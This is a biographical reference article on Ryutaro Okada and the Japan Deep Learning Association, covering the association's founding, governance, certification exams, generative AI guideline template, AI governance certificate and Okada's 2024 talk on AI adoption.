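# Ryutaro Okada, executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association

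## What is the Japan Deep Learning Association, and what is Okada's post there?

Ryutaro Okada (岡田隆太朗, born in Tokyo in 1974) is a Japanese entrepreneur and the executive director of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA), an industry body that aims to make Japanese companies more competitive through deep learning. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and it is the technique behind today's generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Okada helped found the association in 2017 and has held office in it ever since.

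Ryutaro Okada is easy to mistake for Yousuke Okada, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA. JDLA lists both men among its directors, and Ryutaro Okada co-founded ABEJA in 2012. Ryutaro Okada's main listed post is at the association.

### Why a group of start-ups wanted an association

JDLA explained its founders' motives in *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について*, slides on AI, society and training that it presented to a government minister in December 2018. The founders saw deep learning as the kind of technology that arrives once in several decades. They told the minister that Japan had lost on the internet and that they did not want to lose on deep learning as well.

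The founders also objected that people were using "AI" to mean almost anything. Without a way to identify good work, they expected bad work to drive it out, as debased coins drive out sound ones. Presumably they worried that customers who couldn't tell a deep learning system from a relabeled ordinary program would not pay extra for it, and that the firms doing the harder work would then go out of business. They concluded that Japan needed a system for certifying people with deep learning skills. They expected training to lead to wider use in industry, which would make the country more competitive.

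Exams can help counter misleading product labels because knowledgeable customers are harder to fool. In a message as the association's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, calls testing its first and most important activity, because engineers and the companies buying from them both need some knowledge before they can have a practical discussion. The association therefore started with two tests, the G exam, which covers general knowledge of AI for people who use it in business, and the E qualification, which is for engineers who build deep learning systems. It later added a short test on generative AI.

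The start-ups argued for about a year over what such a body should do. They founded JDLA on 1 June 2017 and announced it in November. According to JDLA, members then worked without pay, meeting early in the morning and late at night. JDLA gave that last detail in a pitch to a minister, so it may be slightly exaggerated, but it is plausible for a small start-up body with few staff.

Matsuo has chaired the association from the beginning, and he argued for it as much out of concern for Japanese industry as over loose use of the term "artificial intelligence". He mentioned that he and others had just launched it in a 2017 keynote at a railway company's event, printed as *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will artificial intelligence surpass humans?") (Matsuo, 2018). He told the audience that artificial intelligence has no fixed definition, so even a thermostat qualifies because it switches itself on and off sensibly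 as the temperature changes. By that standard, he said, all information technology qualifies too, and companies are glad to use the name during a boom.

Matsuo thought that much of what people called AI was either ordinary IT or the language processing and data analysis that internet companies had been refining for years, but that deep learning on images and other raw data was different. The best systems' error rate on a standard image recognition task had fallen from about 16 percent in 2012 to under 5 percent in early 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for people. Matsuo compared this to the evolution of the eye. Farms had combine harvesters but no tomato-picking robots, because a combine takes the whole crop, while a tomato picker has to see where the tomatoes are. Building sites and kitchens needed human workers for the same reason.

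He saw an opening here for Japan, which had strong makers of machinery and robots and needed to make up for a shrinking workforce. He thought the tedious work of preparing training data would suit Japanese companies, since steady effort keeps improving the results. But he had come back worried from a visit to Shenzhen the week before. Chinese firms were improving fast in both AI and hardware, and he expected them to take the market for machines that can see if Japan was slow.

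Five years later, in November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, which began the next great wave of AI. Language models, which Matsuo had hardly discussed beyond machine translation, became the centre of the field. JDLA kept its name and stated purpose but widened its audience. By 2024 Okada was presenting AI literacy as something nearly every working person needs. AI literacy here means knowing enough about how AI works, and about the law and ethics around it, to use it sensibly. He tied it to DX, or digital transformation, the usual Japanese business term for rebuilding work around digital technology. This is a considerably larger ambition than the founders' first concern, which was to certify people with specialist skills.

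JDLA's *Association activities* divides the association's work into five fields: promoting use, advising public bodies, training people, working with organisations abroad, and promoting public understanding. Under the last of these, the association returns to the complaint that "artificial intelligence" is so general a term that some people expect too much from it and others worry about what it will do to society.

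### Who runs it and who belongs to it

JDLA is a general incorporated association (一般社団法人), a common legal form for Japanese non-profit bodies. Under Japanese law, the voting members of such an association elect its directors at a general meeting. As of November 2026, JDLA's board had fourteen members, including Matsuo. Six were academics and six came from business, including one former chief executive. The other two were Ryutaro Okada and a lawyer, Taichi Kakinuma.

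Several of the business directors work for companies that sell AI or the means of running it. Tadao Nagasaki is president of OpenAI Japan. Takeshi Izaki is a senior director at NVIDIA, the American company whose chips train and run most large AI models. Yousuke Okada's ABEJA has sold its own Japanese language models since 2023. Satoshi Yagi is an executive at the software company Fujisoft. These ties are unsurprising in an association that promotes an industry, but they matter when reading JDLA's advice, because JDLA urges companies to use AI and these directors' employers gain when companies do. The academics and the lawyer balance this somewhat, though a number of them also work on the technology and want to see it spread.

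The board directly controls at least part of the association's intellectual work. JDLA runs study groups in which people from member companies hear talks on a theme and discuss it, aiming to produce proposals or practical guidance. Under the groups' rules (JDLA, 2023), the board chooses the themes, following a yearly plan that it ties to the general meeting, and appoints the head of each group, who is normally a director. The head then picks deputies and may bring in outside researchers or officials. Staff of any member organisation can attend if they register beforehand.

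Standing committees do the rest of the association's work, and in 2018 there were three. Matsuo led the examinations committee. The business-use committee contributed to the economy ministry's guideline on AI and data contracts and was working on a simpler contract template for young start-ups. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher who is still on the board, led the public affairs committee. Study meetings for members covered topics such as Japan's revised copyright law, the European Union's rules on profiling people from their data, and the debates inside the Partnership on AI, an international group of companies and non-profits (JDLA, 2018). JDLA now describes two committees, one for training and exams and one for law and technology. The legal committee publishes its discussions and tries to establish precedents for using AI.

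The association also has four special advisers, including Hiroshi Komiyama, a former president of the University of Tokyo, and Akio Mimura, the honorary chairman of Nippon Steel. They give the young association some standing with Japan's established companies and universities.

Members fall into four classes. Regular members are companies with deep learning at the core of their business. Supporting members are companies that agree with the association's activities and join at platinum, gold or silver level. Expert members are individuals. Prefectures, cities and boards of education are the fourth class, which did not appear in the 2018 slides. The later figures below come from Okada (2024), *AI時代に求められる人材育成* ("Training people for the age of AI"), the slides for a talk at Ehime University on 18 July 2024.

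| Class of member | December 2018 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular companies | 19 | 46 |
| Supporting companies | 15 | 49 |
| Individual experts | 12 | no figure |
| Public bodies | none listed | 25 |

Regular membership grew nearly two and a half times and supporting membership more than tripled, so the companies backing the association now slightly outnumber the specialists who started it. Nine of the regular members had gone public since joining. The 25 public bodies include prefectures, such as Niigata and Shimane, and the boards of education of Hiroshima and Yamaguchi. They give JDLA a route into local government and schools that a group of start-ups would not ordinarily have.

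The latest company total found is from July 2024. JDLA's *Association Member* lists 20 experts and 13 public bodies, but it looks out of date because it has fewer public bodies than Okada counted in 2024 and gives Matsuo an academic rank he left in 2019. The figure of 20 experts is therefore a rough guide at best. Seven of the twelve experts from 2018 are still on the list.

### From secretary-general to executive director

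According to his profile in the Ehime slides, Okada became secretary-general when the association began in 2017 and was also a director from 2018. The profile adds in brackets that he is "now" executive director, but gives no year. He therefore had that title by July 2024, and he still had it in November 2026. No announcement giving the date of the appointment has turned up.

The three titles carry different powers. A secretary-general (事務局長) runs an association's office, including its staff, events and paperwork, but does not automatically have a seat on the board. When Okada became a director (理事) in 2018, he gained a vote on the decisions his office had to carry out. An executive director (専務理事) is a board member who also runs the association's daily business. Japanese law lets a board choose some of its members to do this alongside the director who legally represents the association.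 The law does not define the title of executive director, and each association settles the details in its own articles.

It is safer to call Okada one of the association's founders, and the one who took charge of its office, than its sole founder. The profile describes him as "establishing" the association in 2017, but JDLA credits the start-ups that spent a year in discussion, and Matsuo said in the 2017 keynote that he had launched it too.

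His position differs from Matsuo's first in how much other work each man has. The University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo* describes Matsuo as a professor of engineering who, besides chairing JDLA, has chaired the Japanese government's AI Strategy Conference since 2023 and sits on the boards of SoftBank Group and Panasonic Holdings. In 2026 he also joined a United Nations scientific panel on AI. With so many commitments, he can hardly manage JDLA's office from day to day. Okada is the only director whose affiliation JDLA lists as the association itself, while the others are listed with a university, a company or a law firm.

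Matsuo's standing as a scientist also makes him the natural person to explain the association's aims to the public, and he still does so. When JDLA introduced a certificate in 2026 for companies with basic controls on their use of AI, Matsuo gave the interview in 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*, a sponsored article on a business news site. Matsuo is also the stronger link to government. The AI Strategy Conference had eight expert members when it first met in May 2023, including Matsuo and Ema, a JDLA board member. The Okada on that list is a lawyer, not JDLA's executive director.

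Okada also speaks in public, often using other people's technical material. Many of the slides he showed in Ehime bear the copyright line of Matsuo's laboratory, and others come from the economy ministry or from Izaki at NVIDIA. This fits his job of bringing researchers, companies and officials together and sharing what they know with a wider audience. It also means that the opinions on his slides may have come from someone else. For example, one of the laboratory's slides describes Japan as starting from a difficult position in generative AI and making the best available moves for the past year. Okada chose to show that judgement, but it came from the laboratory of Matsuo, the association's chair, who was also leading the government's expert discussions on AI at the time.

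## What did Okada do before 2017, and how did he come to AI?

Before 2017, Okada started companies and organised events. The earliest link found between him and AI is ABEJA, a company that began in 2012, and he probably came to the field through it and the business communities he ran afterwards. This is an inference from the dates, because no interview was found in which he explains what drew him to AI. The main source for these years is the profile in his Ehime slides, which covers about two decades in a few lines.

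### The student company and the ones that followed

According to Okada's profile, he started a business while studying at Keio University in Tokyo. If he went to university at the usual age, this was in the mid-1990s. He later sold the business and set up several more companies before 2012.

The Japanese wording is only slightly more precise. The profile's term for the sale, 事業売却, can mean selling a whole company or only its operations, so the original company may have continued in some form. The later ventures were 事業会社, companies that sell goods or services themselves rather than just holding shares in others. He founded them "in succession", so there must have been at least two.

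No press profile found so far names any of these companies. Their line of business is unknown and may have had nothing to do with computers. Their dates, Okada's partners and the buyer of the first company are also unknown.

Ryutaro Okada was therefore 37 or 38 when ABEJA began, and had already founded and sold a business. Yousuke Okada, now ABEJA's chief executive, was 23 or 24 and had already had one start-up fail. Ryutaro's experience may have been useful to the younger founder, but no source found describes how the two men met or divided the work.

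### What ABEJA did in its first years

Yousuke Okada started programming at ten. S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan's Google-backed AI pioneer plots a quantum leap* (2019) describes his path from there to ABEJA. He dropped out of university to work on a photo-sharing service he had started with a friend, but it soon failed. He then joined RichMedia, a Japanese internet start-up, and came across deep learning while working for the company in Silicon Valley. He recalled that no start-up in Japan was focusing on the technique at the time.

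He set up ABEJA in September 2012 with capital of one million yen, a figure from ABEJA's 2023 share filing. The next month, a team from the University of Toronto used deep learning to win a major image recognition contest by a wide margin. ABEJA (2025) says it began its own deep learning research that same month. NTT Plala (2018), an internet and television company, wrote that ABEJA had worked with university AI specialists since its founding and had developed all its deep learning technology itself.

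The first investor was Keisuke Tomimatsu, a former executive director at Morgan Stanley's securities business in Japan. He met Yousuke Okada in 2012 while looking for an engineer for a digital signage company. Tomimatsu found deep learning "scary" at first because it could identify individuals so precisely, but he also saw a business in it. The signage company later merged with ABEJA, and is presumably 移動体付随情報表示装置 (roughly, "information displays attached to moving objects"), which ABEJA absorbed in June 2013.

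Customers were harder to find, because hardly anyone knew what deep learning was. Yousuke Okada settled on retail mainly because shops were more willing than other businesses to work with a start-up. The American software company Salesforce took a stake in ABEJA in December 2014, in a deal meant to widen ABEJA's sales channels. In 2015 ABEJA won a prize in a start-up competition backed by the department store group Isetan Mitsukoshi, and in October it released ABEJA Dashboard, a service for analysing what happens inside shops.

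An online shop can record every page a visitor looks at, while a physical shop may have records only of what people bought. ABEJA used cameras to collect data on visitors to physical shops. Its software counted them and estimated their age and sex, and the shop could compare those figures with its sales. At one Tokyo shopping centre, a clothes shop was struggling to sell a particular brand. On ABEJA's advice, the shop and the centre's operator studied the data and moved the display near an entrance, and sales rose.

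Backlighting or a poster of a fashion model could confuse ABEJA's system, so the company kept a checklist of such problems. It developed the basic functions of its software platform through four rounds of scrapping and rebuilding. By May 2018 its retail service was in about 480 shops, but the company still had only 49 employees that August and had lost 859 million yen over the year, on sales of 683 million.

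None of these accounts of ABEJA's early years mentions Ryutaro Okada having a job there. He may have helped with money, contracts, hiring, introductions or something else.

### Was he a co-founder?

Ryutaro Okada's profile says he "jointly founded" (共同創業) ABEJA, but the company credits only Yousuke Okada. Its 2023 share filing says Yousuke established ABEJA in response to the 2012 breakthrough in deep learning, and its annual report for the year to August 2025 repeats the sentence. ABEJA's *Company* lists Yousuke as founder and does not mention Ryutaro.

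These omissions are weaker evidence than they look. The company page lists current directors, auditors and advisers, so it would leave out a founder who had left. Companies also tend to focus their histories on the chief executive, especially when he still runs the business and is its public face.

ABEJA's shareholder list, which the company drew up before joining the Tokyo Stock Exchange in June 2023, is more useful. The figures below come from the filing and include stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. The percentages also count everyone's options.

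| Holder | Connection with ABEJA | Shares and options | Options only | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousuke Okada | Founder and chief executive | 1,708,100 | 254,600 | 17.76% |
| Naoki Tonogi | Joined in June 2013, later a director | 355,000 | 230,000 | 3.69% |
| Keisuke Tomimatsu | First investor | 354,155 | none | 3.68% |
| Ryutaro Okada | "Outside collaborator" | 109,500 | 1,000 | 1.14% |
| Yutaka Matsuo | Technical adviser | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.10% |

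ABEJA used the label "outside collaborator" (社外協力者) for a group of people who received options, including Matsuo and a lawyer. The label describes their relationship with the company at that point, so it doesn't rule out an earlier role. Unlike Matsuo's holding, Ryutaro Okada's consists almost entirely of actual shares, which he must have acquired some way other than through that grant.

A stake of about one percent would be small for an equal founding partner, even after the company had sold shares to several rounds of investors. It would fit a minor partner who was there at the start, an early backer, or a founder who had since reduced a larger stake. The list does not show when or how he got the shares, so it does not establish which he was. He probably did have an early part in ABEJA, but "co-founder" is his own description, and no early press report has been found to confirm it.

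In May 2023, six years after JDLA began, Okada still owned 108,500 shares in ABEJA, a JDLA member company, and planned to sell 21,700 of them when it went public. At the price ABEJA assumed in the filing, his whole holding was worth about 150 million yen. Matsuo's options gave him a much smaller interest in the company. Both men stood to gain if ABEJA did well, but nothing found suggests that either used the association to favour it. It is not known whether Okada still owns any of the shares.

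### The Ghost in the Shell Realize Project

By 2015 Okada was organising events. *Ghost in the Shell* (攻殻機動隊) is a Japanese science-fiction series that began as a manga in 1989. Its characters connect their brains to computer networks and replace their bodies with artificial ones. The people behind the Realize Project wanted to make some of this real. In *Japan Foundation Response Paper 2*, Michael Hayata comments on Hiroaki Muto's talk about the project and describes its aim as turning the anime's ideas into products such as cyberbrains, cyborgs and smart cities. Hayata thought this could change how people well beyond the series' fans understood robotics and artificial intelligence.

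According to his profile, Okada launched the project and used "content", the usual Japanese business term for entertainment such as anime and games, to create a place where universities and industry could work together. A well-known story presumably helped by giving the two sides something to talk about. For example, a company manager who could not follow a paper on human-machine interfaces might still know which device from the series he wanted to sell.

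Two academics from Keio's graduate school of media design, Masahiko Inami and Kouta Minamizawa, spoke at an information session for the project, according to Keio Media Design's *Press Coverages of Information Session by "攻殻機動隊REALIZE PROJECT"* (2015). Inami was already known for "optical camouflage", a cloak that makes its wearer seem transparent, much like a device in the series. Okada had also been a student at Keio, but no source found shows that he recruited them through the university.

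Okada's profile dates the start of the project to 2015, but press coverage from that year dates it to autumn 2014. The 15 June 2015 headline about the information session may explain the difference. It described the project as getting under way "in earnest" (本格始動), which suggests that the organisers had been preparing for some time before they went public.

The project lasted at least two years. Anime News Network's page *Ghost in the Shell Realize Project* lists a January 2016 report on an upcoming awards ceremony and a May 2017 report on a symposium. The second appeared less than three weeks before JDLA was founded. The site also lists the project among those thanked in the credits of the 2015 film *Ghost in the Shell: The New Movie*.

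Okada's own part is again hard to determine. Only his profile credits him with launching the project, and Muto presented it at the talk that Hayata heard. The two may well have shared the work, with Okada bringing in companies and academics, but this is a guess.

### The Infinity Ventures Summit

Also in 2015, Okada began working on the Infinity Ventures Summit, a gathering for the heads of Japanese IT companies, which had already been running for several years. His profile says he set up the secretariat that ran the summit and became its secretary-general. Such an office typically handles the venue, guest list, speakers and sponsors, and whoever runs it gets to know many company founders.

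Two years later he took the same title, secretary-general, at JDLA. The new association needed someone who could persuade busy company heads and academics to meet and keep attending, and he had been doing that with both groups. This experience probably mattered more than technical knowledge. His profile mentions no training or work as an engineer or researcher.

ABEJA is the most likely reason Okada chose AI over some other industry. The company spent its first years trying to sell deep learning to customers who had never heard of it, and JDLA later tried to solve much the same problem with its exams. ABEJA also says in its share filing that it supported the association's founding. Okada may have met Matsuo through the company, given its early work with university researchers, but ABEJA's page does not give the date Matsuo became an adviser.

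## What has Okada done at the association since 2017, and what other posts has he held?

Under Okada's management, JDLA has built up two large exams, a community for people who pass them, a template for company rules on generative AI, and a certificate for organisations with basic controls on their use of AI. None of the sources found credits him personally with designing any of these, and when they name someone, it is usually Matsuo. Okada's part was probably organising the work and giving talks, such as the one in Ehime. The slides for that talk offer A1-size G exam posters to organisations that want their staff to take the test.

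### The G exam and the E qualification

Anyone can take the G exam (the G stands for "generalist"). Candidates sit it online at home, with no invigilator in the room, and answer about 200 multiple-choice questions in 120 minutes. They have about 36 seconds per question, so they can't look much up. According to Okada's Ehime slides, there were six sittings in 2024, and the fee was 13,200 yen, or 5,500 yen for students. JDLA also held the exam in English on 30 January 2021, with about 220 questions and a fee of 100 US dollars.

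The syllabus starts with the meaning of "artificial intelligence", the field's history and its long-standing problems, such as the frame problem, which is the difficulty of getting a machine to work out which facts matter to a task. It then covers the main methods of machine learning and deep learning, though candidates don't have to build anything. The last part covers using AI at work, including project planning, data collection, contracts, and the laws on copyright, patents, trade secrets and personal information. It also covers ethical questions such as bias and deepfakes. JDLA suggests 30 to 50 hours of study, based on a March 2024 survey of 165 people.

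The E qualification is for engineers and costs more. The 2024 fee was 33,000 yen, with lower prices for students and JDLA members. Candidates go to a test centre in February or August and answer about 100 multiple-choice questions, again in 120 minutes. The questions cover probability, statistics and information theory, then the design and training of neural networks, their use on images and language, and the hardware that runs them. Some questions are about code. Before seeing the paper, candidates choose between PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used toolkits for building neural networks, and they can't switch afterwards.

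Engineers must also have finished a JDLA-accredited course within the two years before the exam. According to its 2018 slides for the minister, the association thought a short exam alone could not measure an engineer's ability, because deep learning models take a long time to train and the results depend partly on chance. The accredited courses therefore include a lot of programming practice. Outside providers run them, and seven companies offered them in December 2018. Providers set their own prices, which candidates pay on top of the exam fee, although labour ministry schemes could cover up to 70 percent of the cost of some courses.

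This makes the E qualification much better evidence of skill than the G exam. Someone who has passed the G exam knows the vocabulary and has encountered the main legal problems. They should at least be able to follow the engineers' discussions on an AI project, but they may not be able to run one.

### How many people have taken them

Okada's slides give running totals for both exams. The 2024 figures go up to June for the G exam and July for the E qualification.

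| Year | G exam candidates | G exam passes | E qualification candidates | E qualification passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,448 | 823 | none | none |
| 2018 | 6,116 | 3,699 | 337 | 234 |
| 2019 | 21,275 | 14,523 | 1,420 | 951 |
| 2020 | 47,375 | 31,695 | 2,462 | 1,660 |
| 2021 | 68,286 | 44,912 | 5,320 | 3,856 |
| 2022 | 88,946 | 57,991 | 7,544 | 5,482 |
| 2023 | 112,305 | 73,929 | 9,721 | 7,018 |
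| Mid-2024 | 124,167 | 82,323 | 10,915 | 7,885 |

By June 2024, about 66 percent of G exam candidates and 72 percent of E qualification candidates had passed. The E exam is harder, but everyone who takes it has just finished a course, which would help explain its higher pass rate. These totals may count people twice if they failed and tried again.

The G exam drew the most new candidates in 2020, judging by the change in its total from year to year. There were 26,100 that year, perhaps because the pandemic kept many office workers at home. The number then fell to about 21,000 a year. In 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, it rose 13 percent to 23,359. ChatGPT may have contributed to the rise, but the number was still below its 2020 peak.

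In December 2018, JDLA told the minister that it was aiming for 100,000 people, but did not make clear whether it meant candidates or passes. The G exam alone had more than 100,000 candidates by the end of 2023. Passes in the two exams came to 90,208 by mid-2024, counting twice anyone who passed both. At the 2023 pace, passes would have reached 100,000 in early 2025, but the table shows the latest totals found.

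Employers account for some of the demand for the G exam. In surveys of candidates in 2022 and 2023, JDLA counted more than 350 companies that recommended the exam to their staff. Of these, 295 helped with the fee and 132 paid some kind of reward. The drug maker Chugai had more than 500 passes in three years, and the banking group SMBC encouraged all its employees to take the exam.

The benefit to companies is less certain. JDLA reported in 2018 that the level of conversation about AI rises in a company when many of its people take the G exam. That is plausible, but it is the organiser's own impression. JDLA also publishes stories of people who got a raise or changed careers after passing, but it chose these successes, and ambitious people who sign up for an exam might have done well anyway.

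The exams also matter to JDLA's finances. If every candidate in 2023 had paid the full 2024 price, the fees would have come to about 380 million yen. The real amount was probably lower, because students pay less, but would still be large for an association of this size. So JDLA has a financial as well as an educational interest in recommending the G exam to office workers in general.

### The community for people who pass

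People who pass either exam get a certificate and a digital badge they can show to employers online. They can also join CDLE, JDLA's community for people who have passed. The idea goes back at least to the 2018 slides, in which JDLA said that many people were struggling with deep learning alone and wanted companions. CDLE holds study sessions, social events and hackathons, short contests in which teams build software. It brings together the two groups the exams are for, people who use deep learning and people who can build it.

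This probably makes up for some of the G exam's weaknesses. A multiple-choice test can't give anyone practice, and what people learn for it soon goes out of date. At a hackathon, a sales manager who has passed the G exam can work with an engineer who knows how to build a model.

JDLA calls CDLE one of the largest communities of AI talent in Japan. The figure of 90,000 it gives beside that description is the number of exam passes, so it shows roughly how many people could have joined. No figure was found for how many did join or still take part. Okada may well have been involved in CDLE, since he had started and run communities before 2017, but his profile doesn't mention it.

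### The response to ChatGPT

On 9 March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT's release, JDLA held what it called an emergency event on the impact of generative AI and how ChatGPT would change the world. It later posted the recording on YouTube.

On 1 May 2023, JDLA published a free template that organisations could use to write their own rules on generative AI. At the time, staff could open ChatGPT in a browser and paste in a customer's contract, and few employers had told them whether this was allowed. A company could fill in its own name and the tools it wanted to cover, then adjust the rest to fit its existing data policies. JDLA described the contents as the minimum that an organisation ought to settle.

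In the template, the organisation first lists the AI tools that staff may use and the purposes for which they may not use them. Staff then need to take care when typing in other people's copyrighted work, registered trademarks and designs, the names and photographs of famous people, personal information, the organisation's own secrets, and anything another company has shared under a confidentiality agreement. Typing something into an outside AI service can mean handing it to a third party, which confidentiality agreements usually forbid.

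Other warnings concern the tool's output. The text may be false. Using it may infringe someone else's rights, and the organisation may have no copyright in it, so competitors could freely copy, say, an AI-generated advertisement. The AI company's terms may also prohibit commercial use or restrict the tool in other ways.

According to Okada's slides, organisations and individuals downloaded the template 50,000 times in its first month. This is good evidence that people wanted it, but some will have read it without using it, and JDLA gave no count of the organisations that adopted it. Version 1.1 followed in October 2023, according to 参考ガイドライン一覧, a list of AI guidelines on a personal website. No source found credits Okada with writing either version.

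By July 2024 JDLA had also added the Generative AI Test, which it describes as a mini-test and offers online in June and December. It checks whether people know enough about tools such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to use them safely and effectively at a company. People can take it without preparing for the much broader G exam.

### From a study group on governance to a certificate

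In July 2020, well before ChatGPT, JDLA started a study group on AI governance and its evaluation. A second phase began in September 2021. According to JDLA's report on the fifth meeting of that phase, *AIガバナンスとその評価研究会（第Ⅱ期）第5回 開催報告* (2022), the group took "governance" to mean management and evaluation by many different parties, and wanted to find out what forms this could take. The meeting, on 10 December 2021, was about education. Michiko Watanabe of Rissho University spoke on teaching data science, and Makoto Koizumi of the Digital Literacy Council and Keio University spoke on organisations and training.

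Okada's office, the JDLA secretariat, did much of the work around such meetings. It wrote the report on this one and, under the association's guide to its study groups, also publishes a group's final results once the board has approved them. The guide's suggested schedule is eight to ten meetings a year, each with a 20-minute talk, 20 minutes of discussion and an hour of socialising. The format looks as if it was designed by people who run business communities, though the guide doesn't credit it to Okada.

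The group's main idea was that trustworthy AI depends on an "ecosystem" of outside parties as well as on the company that builds the system. It applied this idea in a public database, and JDLA's *Histories : The AI Governance Ecosystem* dates the first version to April 2021. The later version, in JDLA's *The AI Governance Ecosystem*, sorts laws, guidelines and organisations by function, with places for lawmakers, standards bodies, auditors, insurers, accident investigators and consumer protection agencies. Under accident investigation, for example, it lists a Japanese transport ministry report on railway accidents in which people were hurt.

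The group seems to have found little on investigating accidents involving AI, so it borrowed from the railways, an older industry. Both insurance headings are empty. The English version also looks neglected. Its newest entry is from April 2023, and it still lists the European Union's AI law as a proposal, although the EU adopted it in 2024. It is useful for seeing what an AI governance system would need, but not for finding current rules.

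After studying AI governance, JDLA began certifying it in 2026 with the AI Governance Core Certification, or "C認証". *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026), a news release from the Tokyo consulting firm IGPI, describes it as the association's first third-party certification scheme and as open to companies, local governments and other organisations. IGPI announced its own certificate on 4 August 2026. The software company Fujisoft received one the same day, according to 富士ソフト (2026).

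In the interview with 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, Matsuo explained the four criteria:

- The organisation knows which AI it uses.
- It has set up a body to deal with the risks.
- It assesses those risks.
- It acts on them.

The first is harder than it sounds. Matsuo gave the example of AI that staff use without the organisation's knowledge and that is connected to its internal systems. The 2023 template set out which tools staff could use, but management can't tell from a written rule whether anyone is following it.

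Matsuo compared the certificate with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that also requires internal audits and regular reviews by top management. JDLA left these out so that smaller companies could manage the process. A company goes to one of JDLA's accredited consulting firms, which checks its arrangements and helps to fix them. The company then applies to JDLA, which reviews the application and decides whether to certify it. Matsuo argued that if something goes wrong later, a certified company can at least show that it knew what AI it was using and had someone in charge of it.

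That benefit is modest. The certificate covers an organisation's procedures, so it is weak evidence of whether a particular AI system gives accurate answers or resists attack. A company with all four in place could still buy a bad product. But a company that has never listed its AI tools should probably start there, and a demanding standard doesn't help a small firm that never attempts it.

JDLA's independence is a bigger problem. The accredited consultants are all JDLA member companies, so members earn money by helping clients meet JDLA's criteria. Fujisoft also has an executive on JDLA's board. None of this shows that JDLA was lenient with anyone, and Fujisoft described controls on data handling, development risks and leaks that would be sensible for any software company. But customers would have more reason to trust the certificate if JDLA published how many applicants it rejected and,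 if it doesn't already, kept directors out of decisions about their own employers.

Okada's part in the scheme is unknown. As executive director he was presumably responsible for getting it running, but neither Matsuo's interview nor IGPI's release mentions him.

### Posts outside the association

Outside JDLA, the only post in Okada's profile that he may have held after 2017 is secretary-general of the Infinity Ventures Summit's office, which is listed without an end date. He could have done both jobs for a while, since a summit takes up much less of the year than an association does.

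Ryutaro Okada is easily credited with posts held by Yousuke Okada of ABEJA, who shares his surname. Speaker profiles from 東京都 (2025), the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, list Yousuke Okada as a mentor since 2020 at DCON, a deep learning contest for students at Japan's technical colleges, which train engineers from the age of 15. Ryutaro Okada's slides include business contests among JDLA's activities, so his office may have worked on DCON, but no source found lists him in a post there.

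Yousuke Okada has also served on several government committees, including the economy ministry's group on AI and data contracts and another on the use of camera images. He chairs a JDLA study group on AI data and the protection of personal information. An "Okada of JDLA" on a committee list is therefore quite likely to be Yousuke. No record has been found of Ryutaro Okada holding a committee seat.

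He is more likely to have had some part in Di-Lite, which defines the digital skills every working person should have, since he featured it prominently in his Ehime talk. In his slides, he recommends passing the national IT Passport exam first, then taking a basic data science test and the G exam. JDLA promotes Di-Lite as a project it works on with the government. The Digital Literacy Council is responsible for Di-Lite, but the only person found speaking for the council is Koizumi, at the governance group's meeting in 2021.

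## What does Okada say about using AI and about its risks?

In his July 2024 talk at Ehime University, Okada argued that generative AI will affect every trade and that an organisation takes a risk by not using it. He thought organisations held back mainly because their staff lacked AI literacy. The talk is the fullest statement of his views found. He gave it at the opening forum of a digital skills training programme, so the audience presumably expected a case for training. No recording or transcript was found, so this account relies on the slides, which may omit qualifications he made aloud.

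### Why organisations should use AI

The first half of Okada's argument relies mostly on other people's material. Okada took a remark by Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, from a 2023 white paper by a project team of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. Kitano compared recent progress in AI to the inventions of the combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet. In the same white paper, Matsuo expected AI to affect nearly all white-collar work.

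Two slides by Izaki of NVIDIA added figures from the consulting firm Accenture, which estimated that language models could heavily affect 40 percent of work on average across industries. The figure was above 50 percent for office support, sales, computing, business and financial operations, and the arts and media. Accenture used American employment levels from 2021, so the figures may not fit a Japanese prefecture well. "Affect" could also mean helping workers as well as replacing them.

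Other borrowed slides gave a national reason, the economy ministry's warning that Japan's trade deficit in computer services could reach about 8 trillion yen a year by 2030. That is more than the 6.9 trillion yen Japan spent on imported crude oil in 2021. The projection is rough because the ministry assumed that the deficit would grow as fast as the domestic cloud market.

Matsuo's laboratory was more hopeful. It reported that 52 percent of Japanese companies had not started on DX, compared with 21 percent of American ones, and multiplied each share by the country's GDP to estimate each country's room for improvement. Japan's came to 37 percent of America's, although its economy is less than a sixth the size. The measure is crude because some of those companies may have little to gain from DX.

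The conclusion that "Not using it is the risk" (活用しないことがリスク) seems to be Okada's own. It appears twice in the deck, alone on a slide and credited to nobody else. He showed it first after survey results on how threatened companies felt by generative AI, and again after results on the problems they had encountered with it, just before introducing JDLA's template for company rules. So he gave the same answer to companies that feared their rivals and to companies that were struggling with the tools.

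The surveys, by the consulting firm PwC, give the slogan only limited support. The autumn 2023 survey covered 912 managers involved in introducing AI at organisations with sales of at least 50 billion yen, so their worries are a poor guide for a small firm in Ehime. Okada also presented some of the 2024 results under the heading "polarisation", because companies differed in how well AI had met their expectations. If some users were disappointed, using AI badly is a risk too, and a company might reasonably wait until it has a task in mind.

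### Why they hesitate

Okada's explanation for the hesitation is on slides from a promotional brochure for the G exam that he included in the deck. One lists what employees wonder about generative AI:

- Is this a tool I can use?
- May I use it without asking anyone?
- Is it safe to put data in?
- When would I use it?
- Why can't I get the output I want?
- Is this output correct?

The brochure attributes all of this to a vague anxiety that comes from a lack of literacy. According to another slide, companies whose DX is going badly may have nobody to lead it, not know where to begin, or buy tools that hardly anyone uses. The slide attributes most of these cases to a company-wide lack of literacy.

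That explains some of it. Someone who knows roughly how a language model works will write better instructions and check the answers. But employees can't learn from a course whether they may use ChatGPT at work, because their employer has to decide that. The models also make mistakes, and even an expert may have to look up an answer to know whether it is right. Cost, old computer systems and managers with other priorities can also hold a company back.

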